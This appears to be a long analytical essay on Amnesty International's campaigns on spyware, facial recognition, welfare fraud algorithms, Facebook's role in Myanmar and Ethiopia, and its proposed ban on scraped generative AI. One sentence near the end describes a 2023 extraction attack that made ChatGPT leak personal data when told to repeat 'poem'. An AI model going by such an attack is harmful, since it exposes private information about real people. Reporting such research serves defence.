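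Police can reply that suspects use encrypted apps, so hacking a phone may be the only way to read their messages. Amnesty's definition leaves some room for this, because it would not permanently ban a tool that copied one conversation and kept a log that investigators could not alter. Like the proposed ban on weapons that nobody can control, the definition depends on how the product works rather than on who buys it.

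### The lawsuits against NSO

WhatsApp has had more success in court than the people Pegasus targeted. A federal court in California ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024, a jury awarded damages in 2025, and NSO has appealed, according to Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reported that Judge Phyllis Hamilton granted a permanent injunction but cut punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million. MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reported that NSO was still contesting the judgment in August 2026.

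In October 2026 Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt of the injunction. WhatsApp had found 23 new accounts that it linked to NSO testing, but it withheld details of its methods to avoid helping spyware makers escape detection. Hamilton called this decision "a calculated risk", according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026).

Someone used Pegasus against journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, at least 226 times in 2020 and 2021. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge dismissed the journalists' case before trial because they had not shown that it belonged in California, as Smalley reported in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (2026). Their lawyers plan to appeal. WhatsApp won its case under computer misuse and contract laws, so its victory protects a company's servers more directly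 than anyone's privacy.

### Ban the Scan in New York

Amnesty launched Ban the Scan, its campaign against facial recognition, on 26 January 2021, two months before Callamard took office. The campaign began in New York, where police used the technology in about 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019.

Thousands of volunteers went through images of the city's intersections and found more than 25,500 public and private cameras. Amnesty and its partners compared the cameras' locations with police records of stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping and searching pedestrians on suspicion. Areas with more stops were also more exposed to cameras, according to Amnesty International's *New Research Finds Facial Recognition Technology Is Reinforcing Racist Stop-and-Frisk Policing* (2022). In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, the concentration of cameras rose with the share of non-white residents.

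Amnesty's title claims more than this evidence supports. The volunteers counted cameras "compatible" with facial recognition, meaning police could run the software on their footage, but could not see whether police did. Busy or high-crime areas might attract both more cameras and more stops, so the correlation does not prove that one reinforces the other. It does show who would face most of the surveillance if police ran facial recognition on all these cameras.

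The lawsuit for police records produced more direct evidence. When the police refused Amnesty's request for files on the surveillance of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, Amnesty sued with help from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group. In 2022 a court ordered the police to release more than 2,700 records. The two groups published their first findings in November 2025, in Amnesty International's *USA* (2025).

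Police ran a facial recognition search on two men at a New Year's Eve celebration after someone reported that they were not dancing and that one had spoken a Middle Eastern language. Officers also searched for two singers because of a music video, and for a protester who had written "cops should die". The department stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015, after finding too many errors. The groups call the technology's use "frequent" but also say it happened "on several occasions". The examples prove that police searched for people over lawful speech, but not how often they did so. Amnesty was still campaigning for a ban in New York when it published the examples.

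### How false matches happen

Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers and measures how close these are to the numbers for another face. To unlock a phone, it compares the user's face with a single stored one. To identify a stranger, it compares the face with every entry in a database and reports those whose similarity is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people police are looking for.

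Suppose police scan 100,000 people at a stadium, and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of them to someone on a watchlist. That produces about 100 false alarms. If 20 wanted people are in the crowd and the software finds them all, five of every six alarms will still be wrong. The 0.1% is the error rate per person scanned. If it were the rate per comparison, a watchlist of 1,000 names would produce a false match for most of the crowd.

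The best systems now do far better than this. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. At that rate, scanning a crowd of 100,000 would produce a false alert about one time in three. Eight of the ten people were Black. This fits the racial bias that Amnesty and other groups cited when they called for a global ban (Amnesty International, 2021), though ten cases are too few to measure that bias.

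Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine* argues that facial recognition is harmful "even when accurate". To find one suspect in a crowd, police must scan everyone, including people they have no reason to suspect. Amnesty considers this inherently disproportionate. People who expect police to identify them may also stay away from protests, and they would have more reason to if the software made no mistakes.

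The case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser, shows how an accurate match can do harm. In August 2020 dozens of New York officers besieged his apartment, alleging that he had assaulted an officer by shouting into a megaphone. One officer held a facial recognition report that matched him to an Instagram photo, according to Amnesty International (2021). Amnesty objects to how police used the match, but does not claim that they had the wrong man.

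Amnesty's argument is less convincing for a single search. If a camera records a murder and detectives compare the killer's face with photographs of people police have arrested, they are not scanning a crowd. Amnesty would ban this too, because it holds that all identification of this kind depends on mass surveillance. That claim is plausible when a company has built the database by copying millions of photos from social media, but harder to defend when the database is a limited set of police photographs.

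### Red Wolf in Hebron

In May 2023 Amnesty published *Automated Apartheid*, a report on facial recognition in the occupied Palestinian territories. Its main finding concerned Red Wolf, a system the Israeli army used at checkpoints in the part of Hebron under full Israeli control, where Palestinians live near Israeli settlers.

According to the report, a camera scans Palestinians as they enter the checkpoint, and the software compares their faces with a database that contains only Palestinians. A soldier's screen then shows whether to let the person through, detain them or stop them for questioning. If the software does not recognise a face, a soldier can identify the person by hand, which adds the face to the database and trains the system. People the system cannot identify may be unable to get home. Amnesty believes that Red Wolf draws on a larger army database called Wolf Pack, which soldiers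 can also search through a phone app, Blue Wolf.

Amnesty also mapped cameras in East Jerusalem, including the Old City and Sheikh Jarrah, and found one or two every five metres across the area it surveyed. Police in the Old City run a camera network called Mabat 2000, which Amnesty says has had facial recognition since a 2017 upgrade.

Amnesty visited both places, interviewed Palestinian residents about what had happened to them, and used testimony from soldiers, some of it collected by Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans. Soldiers who had used Red Wolf could describe what appeared on their screens. But Amnesty could not inspect the software, so the link with Wolf Pack is an inference and the error rate is unknown. In East Jerusalem, as in New York, a visible camera does not prove that anyone runs facial recognition on its footage.

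The Israeli army told the New York Times that it carried out necessary security operations while trying to limit harm to Palestinians' daily lives, but would not discuss its capabilities. Amnesty had identified cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH Security. TKH reportedly said it had no direct dealings with Israeli security forces. That does not rule out sales through a distributor.

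Callamard said that Israel was using such tools to "automate apartheid". Israel rejects that charge, but the objection to Red Wolf does not depend on it. Attacks on soldiers and settlers give the army a legitimate security aim, but a system that scans only one population and can bar people from their own street would need a strong justification under the ban on discrimination. Better accuracy would not justify the system, because it treats Palestinians differently even when it identifies everyone correctly.

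### What the EU AI Act bans

While the European Union negotiated its AI Act, Amnesty asked it to ban police use of facial recognition to identify people in public, whether live or from recordings. Amnesty also asked for bans on predictive policing, on risk profiling of migrants, and on exports of any system the EU prohibited at home, and it got part of what it asked for.

Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or CCTV. It also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions:

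- searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in an emergency, when police must request approval within 24 hours.

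The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as "high-risk". Police may run these searches under conditions that usually include approval by a judge or another authority. In 2025 Hungary changed its laws to let police use facial recognition against people at Pride marches. Scanning a march live to find people committing a minor offence would break Article 5, but police who took photographs and searched for the faces the next day could argue that only the weaker rules applied.

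Article 5 also restricts risk scoring, the ranking of people by a computed likelihood of, for example, committing fraud. It bans social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people's behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Police may not rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. They may still use systems that combine a profile with facts about what the person has done, and they may predict where crimes will happen. The Act classes software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits as high-risk but does not ban it.

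Those high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of them until December 2027. The delay leaves the bans in Article 5 in place but affects the safeguards for searching recorded footage, which matter most where the bans do not apply.

The Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not stop a European company from selling other countries a system that police in the EU could not legally use. Separate EU rules require licences for some surveillance technology exports, but Amnesty International wants a ban on exporting AI systems that are incompatible with human rights. It also objects that police, border and migration authorities are exempt from some of the Act's transparency rules.

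### Video surveillance at the Paris Olympics

In March 2023, while the EU was still writing the AI Act, Callamard published an opinion article in Al Jazeera, *French plans for AI surveillance during Olympics are dangerous*, criticizing the French government's plan to use AI video surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics. Later that month, Amnesty warned that France would undermine the EU's efforts to regulate AI.

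Parliament passed the law in April 2023, allowing a trial until March 2025 of software that searched video for events such as abandoned bags, crowd surges and people moving against the flow. The law excluded facial recognition, so the objection about identifying strangers applies less directly, and Article 5 of the AI Act would not have prohibited the trial. But the software still analysed everyone in view, and a government could later add identification to the same cameras. There was also some basis for worries that the temporary measure would last, since lawmakers tried in 2025 to extend the trial by two years. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it did not belong in the bill that contained it.

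### The case for narrow police use

Police can defend the exceptions in Article 5 without defending permanent surveillance of everyone. If someone has abducted a child and may be taking her through a railway station, software can check thousands of faces in the time officers with a photograph check a few. Officers also misidentify people. A judge can limit the search to that child, that station and a few hours, and police can delete every face that does not match. The London figures suggest that such a search would stop few innocent people.

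Amnesty International answers that safeguards are necessary but not sufficient, because any gap in the law allows abuse. New York police, for example, had a policy on facial recognition, but according to released records, officers got around it by working with the US Marshals Service to have a private company surveil an Instagram account. To use facial recognition in an emergency, a city must also have the cameras and software ready beforehand, and they remain afterwards. Amnesty International's *Scotland* likewise urges police to drop their plans for live facial recognition altogether.

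The risk of abuse is a good reason to reject permanent networks and secret watchlists, but a weaker reason to refuse the search for the child, since police could bring a mobile camera to the station and remove it afterwards. Amnesty would have to show that courts cannot keep such searches rare. New York's experience is not enough to show this, because police there could search without a judge's approval.

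## Welfare algorithms, social media feeds and generative AI

The EU's AI Act lets welfare agencies use software to select people for investigation if they follow its rules for high-risk systems. Amnesty has examined such software in several European countries, and its findings in the Netherlands show how much harm a score can do even when an official makes the final decision.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

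The Dutch government refunds part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so a family can end up owing money. In 2013 the tax authorities, who ran the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to find applications that might be wrong.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked. Developers built it by comparing past applications that were correct with ones that were not. It checked each new application against several dozen risk factors and added up the points for each factor to get a risk score. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They suspended payments to the highest scorers and had an official review each case, but the official could not see why the model had flagged it. One factor was "Dutch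 citizenship: yes/no", and non-citizens got a higher score.

The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If parents labelled fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some families lost their homes, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

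To illustrate with invented figures, suppose citizens and non-citizens commit fraud at the same rate, 2%. An agency checks 5% of citizens at random but 10% of non-citizens, because it uses nationality as a criterion.

| | Citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent applications | 200 | 200 |
| Applications checked | 500 | 1,000 |
| Frauds found | 10 | 20 |
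| Honest applicants checked | 490 | 980 |

The agency now has twice as many proven fraud cases involving non-citizens on file. If developers retrain the model on these files and count every unchecked application as honest, the model will rate non-citizens as twice as likely to cheat. If they use only the checked applications, they will find fraud in 2% of both groups and have no reason to keep the criterion.

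Amnesty relied on official documents and did not inspect the Dutch model. Its main source was a July 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which established that the model used citizenship. This evidence shows that citizenship affected the score, but not how many families the model selected because of it.

The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is unconvincing, because a model that gives non-citizens higher risk scores is scoring people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. The government also pointed out that the regulator had not found that officials stopped anyone's benefits because of nationality. That does not answer Amnesty's objection, which concerned how the model selected people and not the motives of individual officials. Officials also searched by nationality without the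 model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

Amnesty acknowledges that the model was only part of the scandal. If the authorities had picked families at random, the same rules would still have ruined them over missing signatures. If officials had responded to a high score by calling the family to offer help with the form, the model would still have discriminated but done far less damage.

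The government promised at least €30,000 to each wrongly accused parent, and the Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021. Profiling practices have been slower to change. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) reports that a subcommittee of a state commission on discrimination, created after the scandal, called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling in an interim report of 7 May 2026. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission also criticises the student finance agency DUO, whose fraud checks disproportionately targeted students with a migration background.

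In 2021, Amnesty complained that the government's new safeguards for algorithms were all voluntary. The DutchNews headline *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026) suggests that little has changed.

### Denmark, Sweden and France

Denmark's welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark, combines government records on millions of residents, including people who merely live with someone on benefits. The records cover citizenship, place of birth, family, housing, income, health and education. According to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), the agency reportedly had about 60 models in 2019 that searched this data for possible fraud. The models list people for officials to investigate. Amnesty is especially worried about models that look for unusual living arrangements or foreign ties, which are more common among migrants.

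The evidence of discrimination is weaker than in the Dutch case. The agency gave Amnesty redacted documents about some models but refused access to the code and data needed for a full audit. Amnesty therefore mostly describes a risk of discrimination and cannot say how often the models wrongly flag each group. GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's account of the investigation, notes that the Danish authorities disputed specific findings.

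Amnesty's privacy argument does not depend on error rates. A state that pays benefits by household has to know who lives together, but its need for health and education records to catch fraud is less clear. Amnesty considers the collection disproportionate and doubts that it is useful.

Amnesty International UK goes further and suggests that the Danish system is social scoring, which the AI Act bans. Hoosen (2024) reports that the agency denies this and says its practices have a legal basis. The agency probably has the better argument on this point, because it uses its scores to check benefit claims, a use the Act regulates rather than bans.

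In Sweden and France, people outside Amnesty did most of the investigating. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet analysed whom the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's model had selected for investigation. Women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees were over-represented. The agency defended the system as lawful, and in November 2024 Amnesty called on the agency to stop using it. The data show whom the model selected, which Amnesty could not show in Denmark, but not how it calculated the scores.

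La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the source code of older versions of the model used by France's national family benefits fund. Those versions raised the risk scores of people with low incomes and of disabled people who worked, but they don't show how the current model treats people. In October 2024 Amnesty and 14 other organisations challenged the system before France's highest administrative court. Callamard said it treated disabled people, single parents and people in poverty with suspicion from the outset.

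Agencies have a reasonable case for some kind of scoring, since they cannot check everyone and most people checked at random are honest. In the illustration, officials had to check 980 honest non-citizens to find 20 frauds. If one in five people whose tax records showed undeclared earnings had committed fraud, officials could find 20 frauds by checking 80 honest people. Amnesty International would still ban nationality, ethnicity and any "proxies" for them from fraud scoring. But income, address and household size all correlate with ethnicity to some degree, so a strict ban on proxies could rule out most useful factors. A rule requiring agencies to justify each factor and publish the results for each group would be easier to apply.

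### Facebook, the Rohingya and Ethiopia

A recommendation algorithm determines which posts a social media user sees and in what order. It typically estimates how likely the user is to click on, comment on or share each post, then ranks the posts by a weighted sum of these likelihoods. A post that makes people angry attracts comments, so the algorithm shows it to more people, who add more comments. The algorithm can therefore spread incitement without anyone at the company intending it.

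In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Amnesty's 2022 report *The Social Atrocity* argues that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya for years beforehand. In one example, Facebook ran a 2014 campaign that offered users stickers to post in reply to hate speech. According to activists, the algorithm counted the stickers as a sign of interest and showed the hateful posts to more people.

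Amnesty has good evidence that Meta, Facebook's owner, knew of the danger. Activists from Myanmar warned the company repeatedly between 2012 and 2017. Meta also acknowledged in an internal 2016 study that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. The study covered political groups in Germany, so it shows that Meta understood the mechanism but not that it had measured the effect in Myanmar. The activists' warnings are better evidence of what it knew about Myanmar.

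Amnesty says Meta "contributed" to the atrocities. That word has a specific meaning in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company that contributes to abuse should stop and help provide a remedy. A company whose products are only linked to the abuse through a business partner should use its influence to reduce the harm but need not compensate anyone.

Proving that the algorithm changed events is difficult. Myanmar had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and the army planned the attacks and ran its own propaganda accounts. In 2018, UN investigators called the role of social media significant, but said that how far Facebook posts had led to violence still needed to be examined. The claim that Meta contributed requires evidence that the algorithm made the massacres more likely or worse, though not proof that they would otherwise not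 have happened. Amnesty's evidence is mainly the spread of hateful posts and the timing of the violence.

Meta admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar. But it refused Rohingya refugees' request to fund a $1 million education project in their camps, saying it did not engage directly in philanthropy. In December 2021, refugees sued the company in California for more than $150 billion. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the refugees argued that the harm came from Facebook's own design. Callamard said in 2022 that Meta owed reparations.

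The link is easier to trace in Amnesty's 2023 report on the war in northern Ethiopia. Facebook posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and revealed where he lived. His son says he reported the posts to Facebook. Gunmen killed Amare outside his home in November 2021. The son sued Meta in Kenya, and in April 2025 the High Court there ruled that it could hear the case. Amnesty is not a neutral observer of the case, since one of its legal advisers is also a claimant.

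Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) reports that an American jury has since ordered Meta to pay $375 million under state consumer protection law for misleading parents about safety. Witnesses said that Meta's AI moderation produced so many junk reports that investigators could not pursue crimes against children. The briefing places the trial in Los Angeles, but the newspaper article it cites is about a jury in New Mexico. The verdict suggests that victims' lawyers may have more success arguing that a company misled its users than that its algorithm caused harm.

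### The proposed ban on generative AI

That briefing is mainly about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. Amnesty published it on 28 May 2026, and its website uses a different title, *Unlawful by design*. The briefing examines products including ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney and DeepSeek, and calls for a ban on "standalone" generative AI built on "unlawful web scraping".

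Web scraping is the automatic copying of material from websites. By 2020 Common Crawl, an archive of scraped material, covered at least 60 million domains, and it reportedly supplied up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT. Such archives contain personal information about people who never agreed to this use. Amnesty International cites the UN human rights office's view that people keep some right to privacy in what they share publicly. A company that interferes with that privacy must therefore show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. Amnesty holds that indiscriminate mass collection can never meet this test, and says the same of scraped databases for facial recognition.

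Amnesty defines unlawful scraping as mass collection from the web "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". OpenAI told Amnesty that it excludes sources that gather large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Amnesty replied that it had not verified these claims and that they did not directly affect its findings. Under Amnesty's own definition they should affect them, because whether scraping is unlawful depends on whether the developer protects personal data. Meta sent links to its policies, and Google, DeepSeek and Midjourney had not replied when the briefing came out.

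Amnesty also misstates European law when it says OpenAI claims a public interest exception to a general requirement of consent. Consent is only one of six grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. AI developers usually rely on another, "legitimate interests", which requires a real interest, a need for the data, and a fair balance with the rights of the people concerned. In December 2024 the board of EU data protection regulators accepted that developers could in principle train models on this basis, depending on the case. But legitimate interests alone are not enough for using health data and other sensitive information.

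The European cases in the briefing do not settle the question either. Amnesty cites a January 2024 accusation against OpenAI by Italy's regulator and an investigation in Poland, neither of which is a ruling. A Munich court did rule against OpenAI, but over copyright in song lyrics. The law may also become more favourable to developers. TechGDPR, a consultancy, reported that leaked European Commission proposals would make it easier for AI companies to rely on legitimate interests.

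The comparison with facial recognition holds for data collection, since both kinds of developer copy people's data without asking, but it is weaker for how the data is used. A facial recognition database exists to identify individuals, while a language model mostly learns general patterns, though it also memorises some of its data. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal information by telling it to repeat the word "poem" over and over. Developers can reduce such leaks by filtering the training data and testing the model, which would be less drastic than a ban.

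Amnesty argues that companies have a choice, because small language models need less data and many do not depend on invasive scraping. But developers have trained many small models on scraped text or on the output of larger ones. The word "standalone" also leaves a gap, because the ban would cover a chatbot but not the same model inside a word processor.

Besides its objections about privacy, Amnesty would also ban systems that have "demonstrated patterns of discrimination", and it warns that language models used for moderation may wrongly remove posts in languages they handle badly. That last worry is reasonable, but the remedy is better testing and more human moderators in those languages. Amnesty also complains that DeepSeek's model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but this has little to do with scraping, since a model trained entirely on licensed text could censor in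 the same way.

The briefing's case for transparency is much better than its case for a ban. Outsiders cannot judge whether these companies protect personal data unless the companies disclose what they collected and what they removed, and Amnesty wants laws requiring this disclosure.

### Callamard's case for binding rules

In April 2024, while presenting Amnesty's annual report, Callamard warned that AI, facial recognition and spyware could be used to discriminate, disinform and divide. She also blamed a growing lobby against regulation, financed by large technology companies. She favours rules that governments enforce, such as a treaty on autonomous weapons, and expects companies to compensate the people they harm.

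Amnesty International distrusts AI companies' voluntary usage policies, arguing that they move responsibility from the developer to the user and that nobody can enforce them. The organisation's annual report on 2025 found that AI was spreading faster than regulation, according to CADE's *Amnesty International report points to growing role of AI and platforms*.

Binding law can also authorise the practices Amnesty opposes. Denmark's parliament passed the laws that let the welfare agency merge its records. According to CADE's summary, some new rules against online harm may also restrict access to information and free expression. So the binding law that Callamard prefers to pledges only helps if it limits what agencies and companies may do, and if someone outside them can check that they comply.

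In October 2023 Amnesty also signed an open letter criticising Britain's AI Safety Summit for concentrating on remote "existential risks" while neglecting people whom AI was already harming. Compulsory testing and disclosure would help with both problems, so governments need not choose between them. But compensation, which is central to Callamard's approach, works only when victims are still able to claim it. Governments would have to rely on prevention for a catastrophe on the scale that worried the summit's organisers.
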